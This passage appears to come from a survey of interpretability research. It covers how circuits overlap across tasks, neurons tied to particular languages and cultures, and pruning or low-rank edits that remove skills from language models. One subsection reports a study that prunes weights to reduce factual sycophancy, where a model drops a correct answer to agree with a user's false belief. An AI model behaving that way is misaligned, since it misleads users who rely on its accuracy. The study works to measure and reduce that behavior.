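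This much overlap is not typical even of GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for completing years and naming capitals. Only four of the 18 components in the years circuit were also in the color circuit, and only three were in the names circuit. Four of the 16 components in the capitals circuit were in both the color and names circuits, and all four were mover heads.

Merullo and colleagues also used what they knew about the names circuit to improve the model's accuracy on the color task. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but did not single out the wrong colors. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colors, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Forcing only the inhibition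 heads raised it to 81.5%.

The gain is unsurprising because the researchers gave the heads information about which answers were wrong. The better evidence is that the mover heads, which the researchers had not altered directly, attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the names circuit. This suggests that inhibition and copying form a mechanism that works on colors as well as names.

The result is less clear in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task's answer. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the ten heads from the names task in GPT-2 XL still did the same job in the color task, with four copying words and one suppressing them. A model may therefore use the same kind of step in two tasks but rely on different heads for it.

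Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks designed to be related. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or repeating its last symbol, and found a circuit for each operation. The circuits for repeating the last symbol, repeating the whole string, and swapping the first and last symbols also performed well on copying, which each of these operations either includes or can imitate.

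Such scores can be misleading when tasks are related. If the task is to copy the input and repeat its last symbol, a circuit that only copies will get every symbol right except the extra one at the end. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored circuits only at the positions where the two tasks require different outputs. They report that merging circuits produced subnetworks that account for the model's behavior on tasks beyond those of the original circuits. This shows that a transformer can learn reusable parts, but the model was trained only on these operations, which were designed to be combined. A model trained on ordinary text may not have parts that are as separable.

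### Different circuits for one computation

Circuits can also differ when the task stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy meaningless sequences. After reading "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should output "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each combination of model and condition, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

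Circuits from different frequency ranges overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same range. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between ranges and 0.385 within one. This difference is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words with partly different mechanisms. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one condition to the core shared by all five circuits, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81–97% as much as accuracy on the condition the connections came from. Most of these connections also disappeared when the researchers repeated the search. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

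In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a different sequence. In the four larger models, the output followed the other sequence at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two sequences used words from the same frequency range. This is weaker evidence that the computation is the same, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the model has probably already computed the answer.

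Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the method on models that had two different mechanisms, because a method that never detected such differences would give these results too. They trained small transformers to answer by one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

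The study therefore shows that a difference in structure does not prove a difference in computation, but it did not test whether different tasks share a computation. It does provide a standard for judging Hanna and colleagues' overlaps, though a rough one, because the two studies used different models and search methods. If circuits from repeated searches for one task in Pythia-1.4B overlap by only 0.385, then 0.43 for the two directions of the capitals task may be close to the most one can expect. The low cross-task faithfulness of the formal circuits is harder to attribute to noise in the search, since the Pythia circuits transferred well despite their differences.

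### Shared algorithms and shared infrastructure

The circuits for two tasks may share parts because they use the same algorithm, such as finding a repeated word and copying something associated with it. They may also share parts that nearly every task needs, such as those that identify which word a group of tokens forms. Sharing these general parts is little evidence that the tasks are related.

Hanna and colleagues looked for infrastructure by finding the connections present in every circuit. Almost all of them ran from one MLP block to another, and they were spread throughout the model. Every circuit included every MLP block, which fits Li and Subramani's finding of shared blocks. Removing this common network from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

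These figures are hard to reconcile. If the common network made up at least half of every circuit in a model, any two of that model's circuits would have an overlap of at least 1/3. Averaging over the five models may hide large differences between them.

The parts shared by formal and functional tasks do not seem to be a grammar module that functional tasks use to process their English questions. Hanna and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on sums written in symbols and on repeating the last of several random tokens. These tasks contain no sentences, yet their circuits overlapped with those of the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the circuits of the other functional tasks did.

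Researchers can also mistake infrastructure for a specialized part in removal experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) identified "language network" neurons by comparing activity on sentences and on lists of non-words, and found that zeroing these neurons harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that this method tends to select a few neurons with unusually large activity, up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. Even storing the values of such neurons less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so the damage from zeroing them may not be specific to language.

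Overlap alone does not show whether two tasks share an algorithm or only infrastructure. High cross-task faithfulness is better evidence of a shared algorithm, because infrastructure alone should not be enough to perform a task. Merullo and colleagues provide even stronger evidence, because they identified what the shared heads do, found little overlap with two other tasks, and correctly predicted how changing one group of heads would affect another. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between sums and questions about months also test for a shared algorithm, because a shared algorithm should lead to a particular answer after each swap.

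Formal tasks would allow similar predictions. Verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word both require the model to represent whether a noun is singular or plural. A researcher could copy that representation from a run on "The keys on the cabinet" into a run on "First, there were two trults. Now there is one". If the model then produced "trults" instead of "trult", the two tasks would share a representation of number, even if their circuits overlapped very little.

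## Language-specific neurons

Most comparisons of circuits use English prompts, so every task involves the same vocabulary and grammar. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, which makes languages better candidates for skills that have their own neurons. In many models, researchers have found neurons that are active mainly on one language, but they disagree about whether the model needs these neurons for that language. It is also unclear whether the neurons contribute to the model's ability to use the language or only affect which language it writes.

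### Selecting neurons by their activity

Tang and colleagues introduced the standard method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in 2024. The researcher runs a model on text in several languages and records pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is positive. The researcher then rescales these shares to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low when one share dominates:

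qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Consider a hypothetical neuron that is active on 2% of English tokens, 60% of Chinese tokens and 3% of Vietnamese tokens. The rescaled shares are about 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05, and their entropy is about 0.32 nats. A neuron equally active on all three languages would have the maximum entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The hypothetical neuron's entropy is well below that, so it counts as Chinese-specific.

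Researchers usually keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, as Namazifard and Galke (2025) explain in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Researchers also require a minimum level of activity in at least one language. Without this rule, a neuron active on 0.6% of Chinese tokens and on 0.02% and 0.03% of tokens in two other languages would count as Chinese-specific, because it has the same entropy as a much more active neuron with the same ratios between languages.

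The result depends on which languages the researcher includes, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. If the example also included Japanese, and the neuron were active on 60% of Japanese tokens, its entropy would rise to 0.86 nats and it might no longer qualify as language-specific. LAPE also doesn't account for the size of activations. A neuron that has a positive activation on every token gets the maximum entropy, even if its activations are three times as large on Chinese.

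### Neurons for 21 languages

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the selected neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32. Earlier studies of older models had found one cluster in the early layers and another in the late layers. Arora and colleagues, who used a multilingual antonym task instead, describe language neurons as numerous and spread throughout the model.

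Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, about 70% of the 420 that Gurgurov and colleagues list for Swedish (their text gives a slightly higher percentage). Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. This may not hold for every model, since *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites an earlier finding that similar languages do not share many neurons in BLOOM, an older multilingual model.

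Languages with non-Latin scripts had more neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages. Llama-3.1-8B had 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but only 284 for German and 269 for French. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex scripts require dedicated neurons. The choice of languages probably contributes as well. Seven of the 21 languages are Germanic, so a neuron that responds to German is likely to respond to several of the others, which raises its entropy. Tibetan's only relative in the set is Chinese.

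### Testing whether the language needs them

A neuron can respond to a language without being necessary for processing it. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore selected neurons by their contribution to the model's output, estimated on many texts with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique on which RelP is based. It set to zero the outputs of neurons whose contributions were concentrated in a few large values for one language but not for the others. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B on one multiple-choice test per language.

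| Neurons zeroed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected changed these scores by at most about 1 point. Zeroing the relevance-based neurons had a much larger effect, but it was not very selective. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points and English accuracy by 10.6, a selectivity of 4.3 points. The English neurons had a selectivity of only 1.9 points. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy more than Chinese accuracy, and zeroing a random set of the same size lowered Chinese accuracy twice as much as zeroing the Chinese neurons did. Le and Li's description of the neurons as selective but not exclusive fits the Vietnamese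 set best.

They also zeroed the same neurons in the chat version of the model. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons had a more selective effect there, lowering accuracy by 12.0 points on Vietnamese and by less than 3 on English and Chinese. But zeroing the English neurons harmed open-ended answers in Vietnamese more than in English. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings fell from 7.0 to 3.2 for the Vietnamese answers and from 8.0 to 5.9 for the English ones.

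Selecting neurons by activity can also find ones that matter. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) measured the average size of each neuron's activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code. For each of the four, they zeroed the 2% of neurons that were most active on it relative to the other three. They then measured how much more this increased the model's loss than removing random neurons did. Loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

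Damage to the intended kind of text averaged 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B. Average damage to the other kinds was within 0.06 nats of zero in every model. Removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised its loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. These results need replication because the preprint is unfinished and gives two different values, 94% and 72%, for the share of the maximum damage that 2% of neurons account for.

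If a neuron is almost always near zero on English text, setting it to zero can hardly affect English. Selecting neurons this way largely guarantees little damage to other languages, so only the damage to the intended language is informative. Le and Li's method offers no such guarantee, because a neuron can contribute in a concentrated way to Vietnamese and still contribute steadily to English.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to four academic subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity on one subject, whereas about 1% had that much on one language or on code. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time. Armstrong and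 colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training data contain separate tokens. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different data.

### Comparing whole distributions of activity

The most precise selection so far comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). For each neuron, the method compares the full distributions of activation values in every pair of languages k and k′:

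overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method then divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It can therefore find a neuron that is positive on every language but much more active on one. It can also find a neuron that is negative mainly on one language, since these models' activation function lets small negative values through.

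The experiments covered seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The researchers replaced the selected neurons' activations with their average over the other languages, rather than zeroing them. In Llama, this raised the loss by an average of 1.20 nats on the intended language and 0.006 on the others. Shifting random neurons by a comparable amount raised the loss by only 0.013 on both, so the size of the shift does not explain the 1.20-nat increase.

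Removing the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much on-target damage per neuron as removing LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. The advantage was smaller in ordinary tests. On Belebele, a reading test, removing the new method's neurons lowered accuracy in the intended language by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's. On MGSM, a set of multilingual math word problems, the drops were 9.4 and 7.0 points.

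Removing the neurons that the method assigned to Chinese alone barely harmed performance in Chinese. About 93% of Llama's Chinese neurons also belonged to at least one other language, most often Japanese, which uses many of the same characters. Replacing the activations of 232 neurons shared by only these two languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Neither Le and Li nor Armstrong and colleagues included Japanese, so some of their "Chinese" neurons may also serve Japanese.

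### A shared core with language-specific edges

Languages also depend on parts of the model they share. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* studied individual weights in six models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model further on English, Chinese and French and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient. They called weights important in all three languages the core, and weights especially important in one language language-specific. They then zeroed the top 1% of weights in each group.

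Removing the core weights from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so higher is worse.) Across the models, removing the core weights also reduced the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60% in people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

Removing language-specific weights did less damage. It mainly worsened predictions for native speakers of the matching language, and the model's internal representations of the three languages stayed separate. Removing English or French weights affected predictions for English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

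These results suggest a shared core with smaller language-specific additions, and the spread of damage in Le and Li's experiment would also fit this. But the core may not be specific to language. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity because removing them harms the model's performance on every kind of text, and the core may similarly include weights that the model needs for any input.

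*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) offers a possible account of how the shared and separate parts connect. It reports neurons that help move the model's internal state between language-specific regions and a region for meanings that all languages share. Only one of the two types of these neurons is mostly language-specific, so a search for neurons that respond to only one language would miss many that the model needs for that language.

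None of these experiments tests whether a model can use a language with only that language's own neurons and the shared core. Pruning a model down to a single language would test this.

### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke asked whether models also have neurons for cultures. They collected 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey answers, social norms and similar material for six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. They applied the LAPE formula to these texts to select culture neurons, and to Wikipedia to select language neurons. On average, 56.7% of culture neurons were "pure", meaning that they were not also neurons for the associated language.

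In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons changed perplexity on the cultural texts about 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons did. The effects on texts from other cultures were small, and zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Namazifard and Galke conclude that much of the model's cultural knowledge is separable from language.

The experiment does not fully separate language neurons from culture neurons, because each culture comes with its own language. A neuron that responds to informal German might be active on German proverbs and survey answers but too rarely on Wikipedia to count as a German neuron. The method would then misclassify it as a pure culture neuron. A better test would compare cultures that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, or translate the same proverbs into several languages. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model has lost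 cultural knowledge, such as what a proverb means.

### Knowing a language or choosing to write it

Perplexity has a more general problem as a measure of language ability. Ignoring tokens that several languages share, one can divide the loss on the correct next token into two parts:

−ln P(token) = −ln P(language) − ln P(token | language)

The first part concerns which language comes next, and the second the right token within that language. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to continuing in Chinese and, if it does, a 50% probability to the right token. If an ablation lowers the first probability to 9% and leaves the second unchanged, the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, even though the model predicts tokens within Chinese as well as before. The large increases that Armstrong and colleagues measured could therefore reflect a change in the choice of language, a loss of competence,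 or both.

Several results suggest that the choice of language accounts for much of the effect. Gurgurov and colleagues read out the most likely tokens at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the language of the answer emerged mainly in layers 25 to 30, where many language neurons are. They also asked the model six simple questions in each of the 21 languages, each time suppressing the neurons for the question's language and adding the usual activity of the neurons for another language. With the largest sets of neurons they tried, the model answered in the intended language 55.4% of the time. Activating the new language's neurons without suppressing the old ones worked 43.3% of the time.

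In one example, the researchers suppressed the model's German neurons, activated its Japanese ones, and asked it in German how it was. It replied in Japanese that it was well, so it could apparently still understand the German question. However, this is a selected example with an easy question, and the success rates measure the language of the answers rather than their quality.

Suppressing a language's neurons without activating others also tended to change the language of the answer. When Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed the English neurons and asked 70 English questions, the model often answered in Spanish or French. When they suppressed the French neurons as well, it answered mostly in Russian. Some English answers remained, so these neurons do not fully control the output language. Arora and colleagues likewise found no single neuron that controls it.

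The choice of output language may depend on separate groups of neurons. In the distribution-based study, the researchers split Llama's English neurons by whether their average activity on English text was positive or negative. They then tried to switch the model's output between English and six other languages, using one of these groups together with the other language's neurons. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language.

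| English neurons used | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| 61 selected by LAPE | 97% | 1% |
| 68 positive | 96% | 15% |
| 68 negative | 43% | 76% |

The positive neurons worked better for switching into English, and the negative ones for switching out of it. LAPE measures only positive activity, so it misses neurons that matter for switching out of English. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) draws a related distinction between neurons that respond to a language and those that make it the model's default, meaning the language in which the model begins an answer before the content constrains the choice.

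Tests that don't require the model to write in the language should come closer to measuring competence. Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English versions of two tasks and tested the models in other languages. In one of the tasks, XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Zeroing LAPE's neurons for the test language increased perplexity significantly but never lowered XNLI accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

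In XQuAD, the model has to answer with a phrase from a passage in the test language. Zeroing the same kind of neurons lowered the share of exactly correct answers in all six combinations of model and language, by 9 to 33 points. Llama's score on Chinese, for example, fell from 56% to 33%. These drops are large, although Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing does not significantly degrade performance. One would expect this contrast with XNLI if the neurons matter mainly for producing text in the language, but XQuAD may also require closer reading, which could explain the contrast instead.

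Mondal and colleagues mainly asked whether strengthening language neurons would help models apply what they had learned in English to other languages. Setting the neurons to their average or to a high value gave no consistent improvement, and fine-tuning them worked no better than fine-tuning random neurons. If the neurons contained most of the model's competence in a language, one might expect training them to help somewhat.

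Gurgurov and colleagues do report gains, mostly modest, from adding to the neurons' activity instead of replacing it. But they did not train the models on the tasks first, and a model without that training may sometimes answer in the wrong language. Correcting this would raise its score without improving its knowledge of the right language. Scores in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any language, which also suggests that the gains did not come from competence in a particular language.

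Some competence does seem to depend on language-specific neurons. Belebele is a multiple-choice test, so lowering the probability of all Hindi tokens, for example, would affect all the options in a Hindi question about equally. Yet removing the distribution-based neurons eliminated 22% of Llama's above-chance accuracy in the intended language and 27% of SmolLM3's. Most of the ability to understand the language therefore survived. Removing Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons eliminated all of LLaMA2's above-chance accuracy on the same test in Vietnamese, but it also considerably damaged the model's English.

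To test directly whether a model's Chinese neurons affect only the choice of output language, researchers could remove them and then ask the model to answer Chinese questions in English and English questions in Chinese. If the neurons affect only that choice, the English answers should remain correct. Restricting the output to Chinese tokens should also restore good Chinese answers, because the restriction would set the language.

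## Pruning a skill out, and pruning down to a skill

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a network, usually by setting weights to zero. Developers mostly prune models to make them smaller and faster, but researchers can also use pruning to test whether a skill is localized. They can prune a skill out by deleting the parts it seems to depend on, then check whether the skill is gone and the others remain. This tests whether those parts are necessary for that skill but not for others. They can also prune a model down to one skill by deleting everything else, which tests whether the remaining parts are sufficient for it.

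Showing that parts of a model are sufficient for a skill is harder than showing that they are necessary. A researcher can disable arithmetic by deleting one step that every calculation needs, such as fetching the numbers, but preserving it requires keeping every step, including those it shares with other skills. If arithmetic shares most of the model with other skills, nobody can prune the model very far without damaging arithmetic, even if a few parts are used mainly for arithmetic.

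### Pruning out the ability to code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding from several older models with a method they call selective pruning. It compares each neuron's activity on code with its activity on general text:

score(n) = importance(code, n) / [importance(general text, n) + ε]

Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the dataset, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, while another averages 3.0 and 2.5. The first scores about 6 and the second 1.2, so the method deletes only the first, although the second is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each round, because other parts of a model may take over the function of the deleted neurons.

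In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning reduced the accuracy of next-token predictions by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text. Lighter pruning reduced it by 35% on code and 5% on general text. For smaller models, the table shows the largest difference between the two drops, in percentage points. "Attention neurons" are the entries of a head's vector before its final matrix.

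| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Of the four models, Pythia had the least separable MLP neurons. It was also the only one trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage redundancy and so make skills harder to separate. But four models are too few to show that dropout is the cause. The models also differ in other ways (RoBERTa, for example, fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one), and Pythia's attention neurons were the most separable.

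Separability also depended on the pair of skills, with Python harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Code may be unusually easy to prune out because many of its tokens are rare in prose. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that were active mainly on Python code, but none whose activity was similarly concentrated on one academic subject. As with language neurons, choosing neurons that are nearly inactive on general text makes it likely that removing them will preserve performance on general text.

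### Low-rank edits

Skills need not line up with neurons, so Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, edited directions in the weight matrices instead. They replaced a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where A has only r rows, B has only r columns, and α sets the size of the edit. With r = 2, the edit computes two numbers from the input and uses them to add a mixture of two fixed vectors to the output. Such an edit is called low-rank. Fu and colleagues trained the edits to shrink the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers on one skill. Their training also penalized large edits, and any effect of the edits on general text.

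They applied this to five skills in Llama-3.2-1B, limiting each edit to ten components. To check what else the model had lost, they tested it on about 50 questions from each of 24 tasks, on which the unedited model averaged 50%.

| Skill removed | Drop on that skill | Average on the 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 points | 49% |
| Common sense | 21 points | 47% |
| Indirect object identification | 43 points | 49% |
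| Moral reasoning | 28 points | 50% |
| Analogical reasoning | 20 points | 48% |

Perplexity on general text hardly changed. Fu and colleagues also used eight established methods to choose ten components and added noise to them. When the target was indirect object identification, the noise lowered accuracy on that task by 18 to 38 points, but it also reduced the average on the 24 tasks to 25% or less. The low-rank edits were clearly more selective, though perhaps only because Fu and colleagues had trained them to preserve performance on general text, and they could not train the noise to do this.

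The results are imprecise because each skill's own test had only about 20 to 40 questions, so a drop of 20 points means at most 8 questions. The average over 24 tasks can also hide a large loss, since a fall from 50% to 48% could mean 2 points lost on every task or 48 points on one. The two columns also use different measures. The target score only checks whether the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, while on the 24 tasks the model has to write the answer.

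Fu and colleagues conclude that skills occupy low-dimensional subspaces, partly because larger values of r generally did not remove skills more effectively. On common sense, for example, accuracy fell by 21 points with r = 2 but by only 3 with r = 4. However, an edit with r = 4 can do anything an edit with r = 2 can, so this difference must come from the training or chance.

A low-rank edit can also disable a skill without changing the parts of the model that perform it, because the signal the edit adds may overwhelm the right answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions sufficient to disable a skill may not be its unique or minimal causal representation. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that skills can be selectively suppressed than evidence of where those skills are located.

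### A thousand weights

Setting weights to zero avoids this problem because it adds no new signal. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed only 1,000 weights each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about one in ten million, to reduce factual sycophancy. A model shows factual sycophancy when it abandons a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. This is a behaviour rather than a skill, but the experiment has unusually good controls.

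For each weight w, they estimated how much zeroing it would change the loss ℓ on a given response:

Δ = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

They averaged each weight's Δ over 512 sycophantic responses. A high average means that zeroing the weight should make such responses less likely. They also averaged the absolute value of Δ over neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and protected the weights with the highest averages. They then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for sycophancy. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 random weights from the same matrices, matched to the first set by which tenth of their matrix's magnitude range they fell in.

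On new questions, pruning reduced how often Llama gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5%, while the random control left the rate at 57.4%. When the user objected after the model had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, although Shapira and colleagues had not used these objections to choose the weights. Qwen showed similar drops. On 12 general tests, including reading, factual knowledge and programming, neither model lost more than 3.7 points.

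Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models still accepted corrections from reliable sources, such as a textbook or an expert. This test helps show whether the weights are specific to sycophancy. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that answer's probability.

| Claim | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
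| False, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of the user's false claims by 35% and the effect of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The pruned weights therefore seem to contribute more generally to revising an answer in response to a claim. Both models could still work out the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

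Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights it selected were also in the sycophancy set. Repeated sycophancy searches with new examples shared 70–85% of their weights, so the reliable-source and sycophancy sets differ by more than search noise would explain. With the 12 general tests alone, the researchers would have missed most of what these weights do.

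### Pruning down a network with known skills

It is hard to judge how well pruning isolates a skill in a language model because nobody knows in advance which skills depend on each other. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark therefore trained small networks on an artificial task with a known hierarchy of skills.

The input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Each control bit has its own set of task bits. When only one control bit is on, the network must output the parity of that bit's set, which is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. When several control bits are on, it must output the parity of all their sets together.

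For example, suppose three sets contain the bits 100, 110 and 111. Their parities are 1, 0 and 1. Together they contain six ones, so the combined parity is 0, which is also the parity of 1, 0 and 1. A network that has learned the three simple skills only needs to combine three answers, while a network without them has to consider all nine bits at once.

This hierarchy greatly affects learning. In one experiment, the combined skill was to compute the parity of 16 bits, made up of four sets of four. Of 40 networks whose training data included the simple skills, 27 learned the combined skill, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined skill learned it within 2 billion. A developer who wants only one narrow skill might therefore have to train a broader model first and then prune it. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not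 claim that ordinary skills show such a strong effect.

To test the pruning, they trained networks on two separate families of skills. Each had three simple skills and one combined skill, which can be called X in the first family and Y in the second. They tried to keep X and remove Y as follows:

1. Delete each neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on X changes.
2. Permanently delete the neurons that matter least for X.
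3. Train the pruned network briefly on X.

The training in the third step is too short for a network to learn X from scratch, so X can return only if some of its mechanism survived.

Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could without losing X, but they could often still recover some of Y. They conclude that skills are often not perfectly localized to prunable parts. The simple skills in X and Y don't need to share neurons, because they use different task bits. But X and Y both combine three parities, so they could usefully share that final step.

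The result also varied with the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and other random choices in training. With some seeds, pruning down to X did eliminate Y. Whether two skills share neurons can therefore depend partly on chance. Researchers usually have only one trained copy of a large language model, so they cannot tell whether another training run would have separated its skills differently.

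### Moving a skill into fewer neurons

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on X with a penalty called the group lasso. Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias:

penalty = λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Here θᵢ is a single weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when weights are concentrated in a few neurons than when they are spread out. If one neuron's squared weights add up to 25 and another's are all zero, the square roots add up to 5. If each neuron has half of the 25, they add up to about 7.1. Training therefore tends to push all the weights of some neurons to zero, and neurons used only for Y lose their weights because keeping them doesn't reduce the loss on the training data.

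After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing X, and they could not recover Y at any level of pruning. This shows that a network can perform X with a smaller set of neurons. Because the penalty changed the network, X may not have been in those neurons before the training.

They also took a larger network that recognized handwritten digits and pruned it to recognize only the even ones. Pruning needed less data than training a small network from scratch or training one to imitate the large network. Of the three methods, only pruning could consistently produce networks that had fewer than 25 hidden neurons and were 97% accurate.

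Michaud and colleagues also tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B down to Python. Deleting the MLP neurons with the lowest estimated importance for Python quickly raised the model's loss on Python files, but further training on Python brought it back down. After a moderate amount of this training, deleting random neurons worked about as well. They take this as a sign that the model does not have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their importance scores can identify. The training may also have erased an initial difference between the two methods. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unknown which other skills survived.

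This result is compatible with that of Pochinkov and Schoots, who found neurons that matter much more for code than for general text, though the two seem to conflict. A model may have some neurons that it needs only for code, so that deleting them disables its coding ability, while most of the neurons it needs for code also serve other skills.

### Pruning down to German

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) partly answer whether German could survive without the rest of the model in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*. Their method, Cus-Prun, deletes neurons that seem irrelevant to a chosen language, subject or task. A "neuron" here is a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention heads. For German, they ran Llama3-8B on a varied set of German texts and measured how much removing each neuron changed its layer's output. They deleted the neurons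 that consistently had the least effect, about 25% of the total, and did not train the model afterwards.

| Test | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests in English | 64.1 | 54.7 | 15% |
| XQuAD in German | 52.9 | 48.3 | 9% |
| XNLI in German | 62.0 | 56.8 | 8% |

All three scores fell moderately, whereas both German scores would have stayed the same if German were fully separable and the method had found the right neurons. The English score could then have fallen by any amount, depending on how many of the deleted neurons English needed. It would have fallen to chance if Zhao and colleagues had deleted everything that German does not use and the two languages shared no parts.

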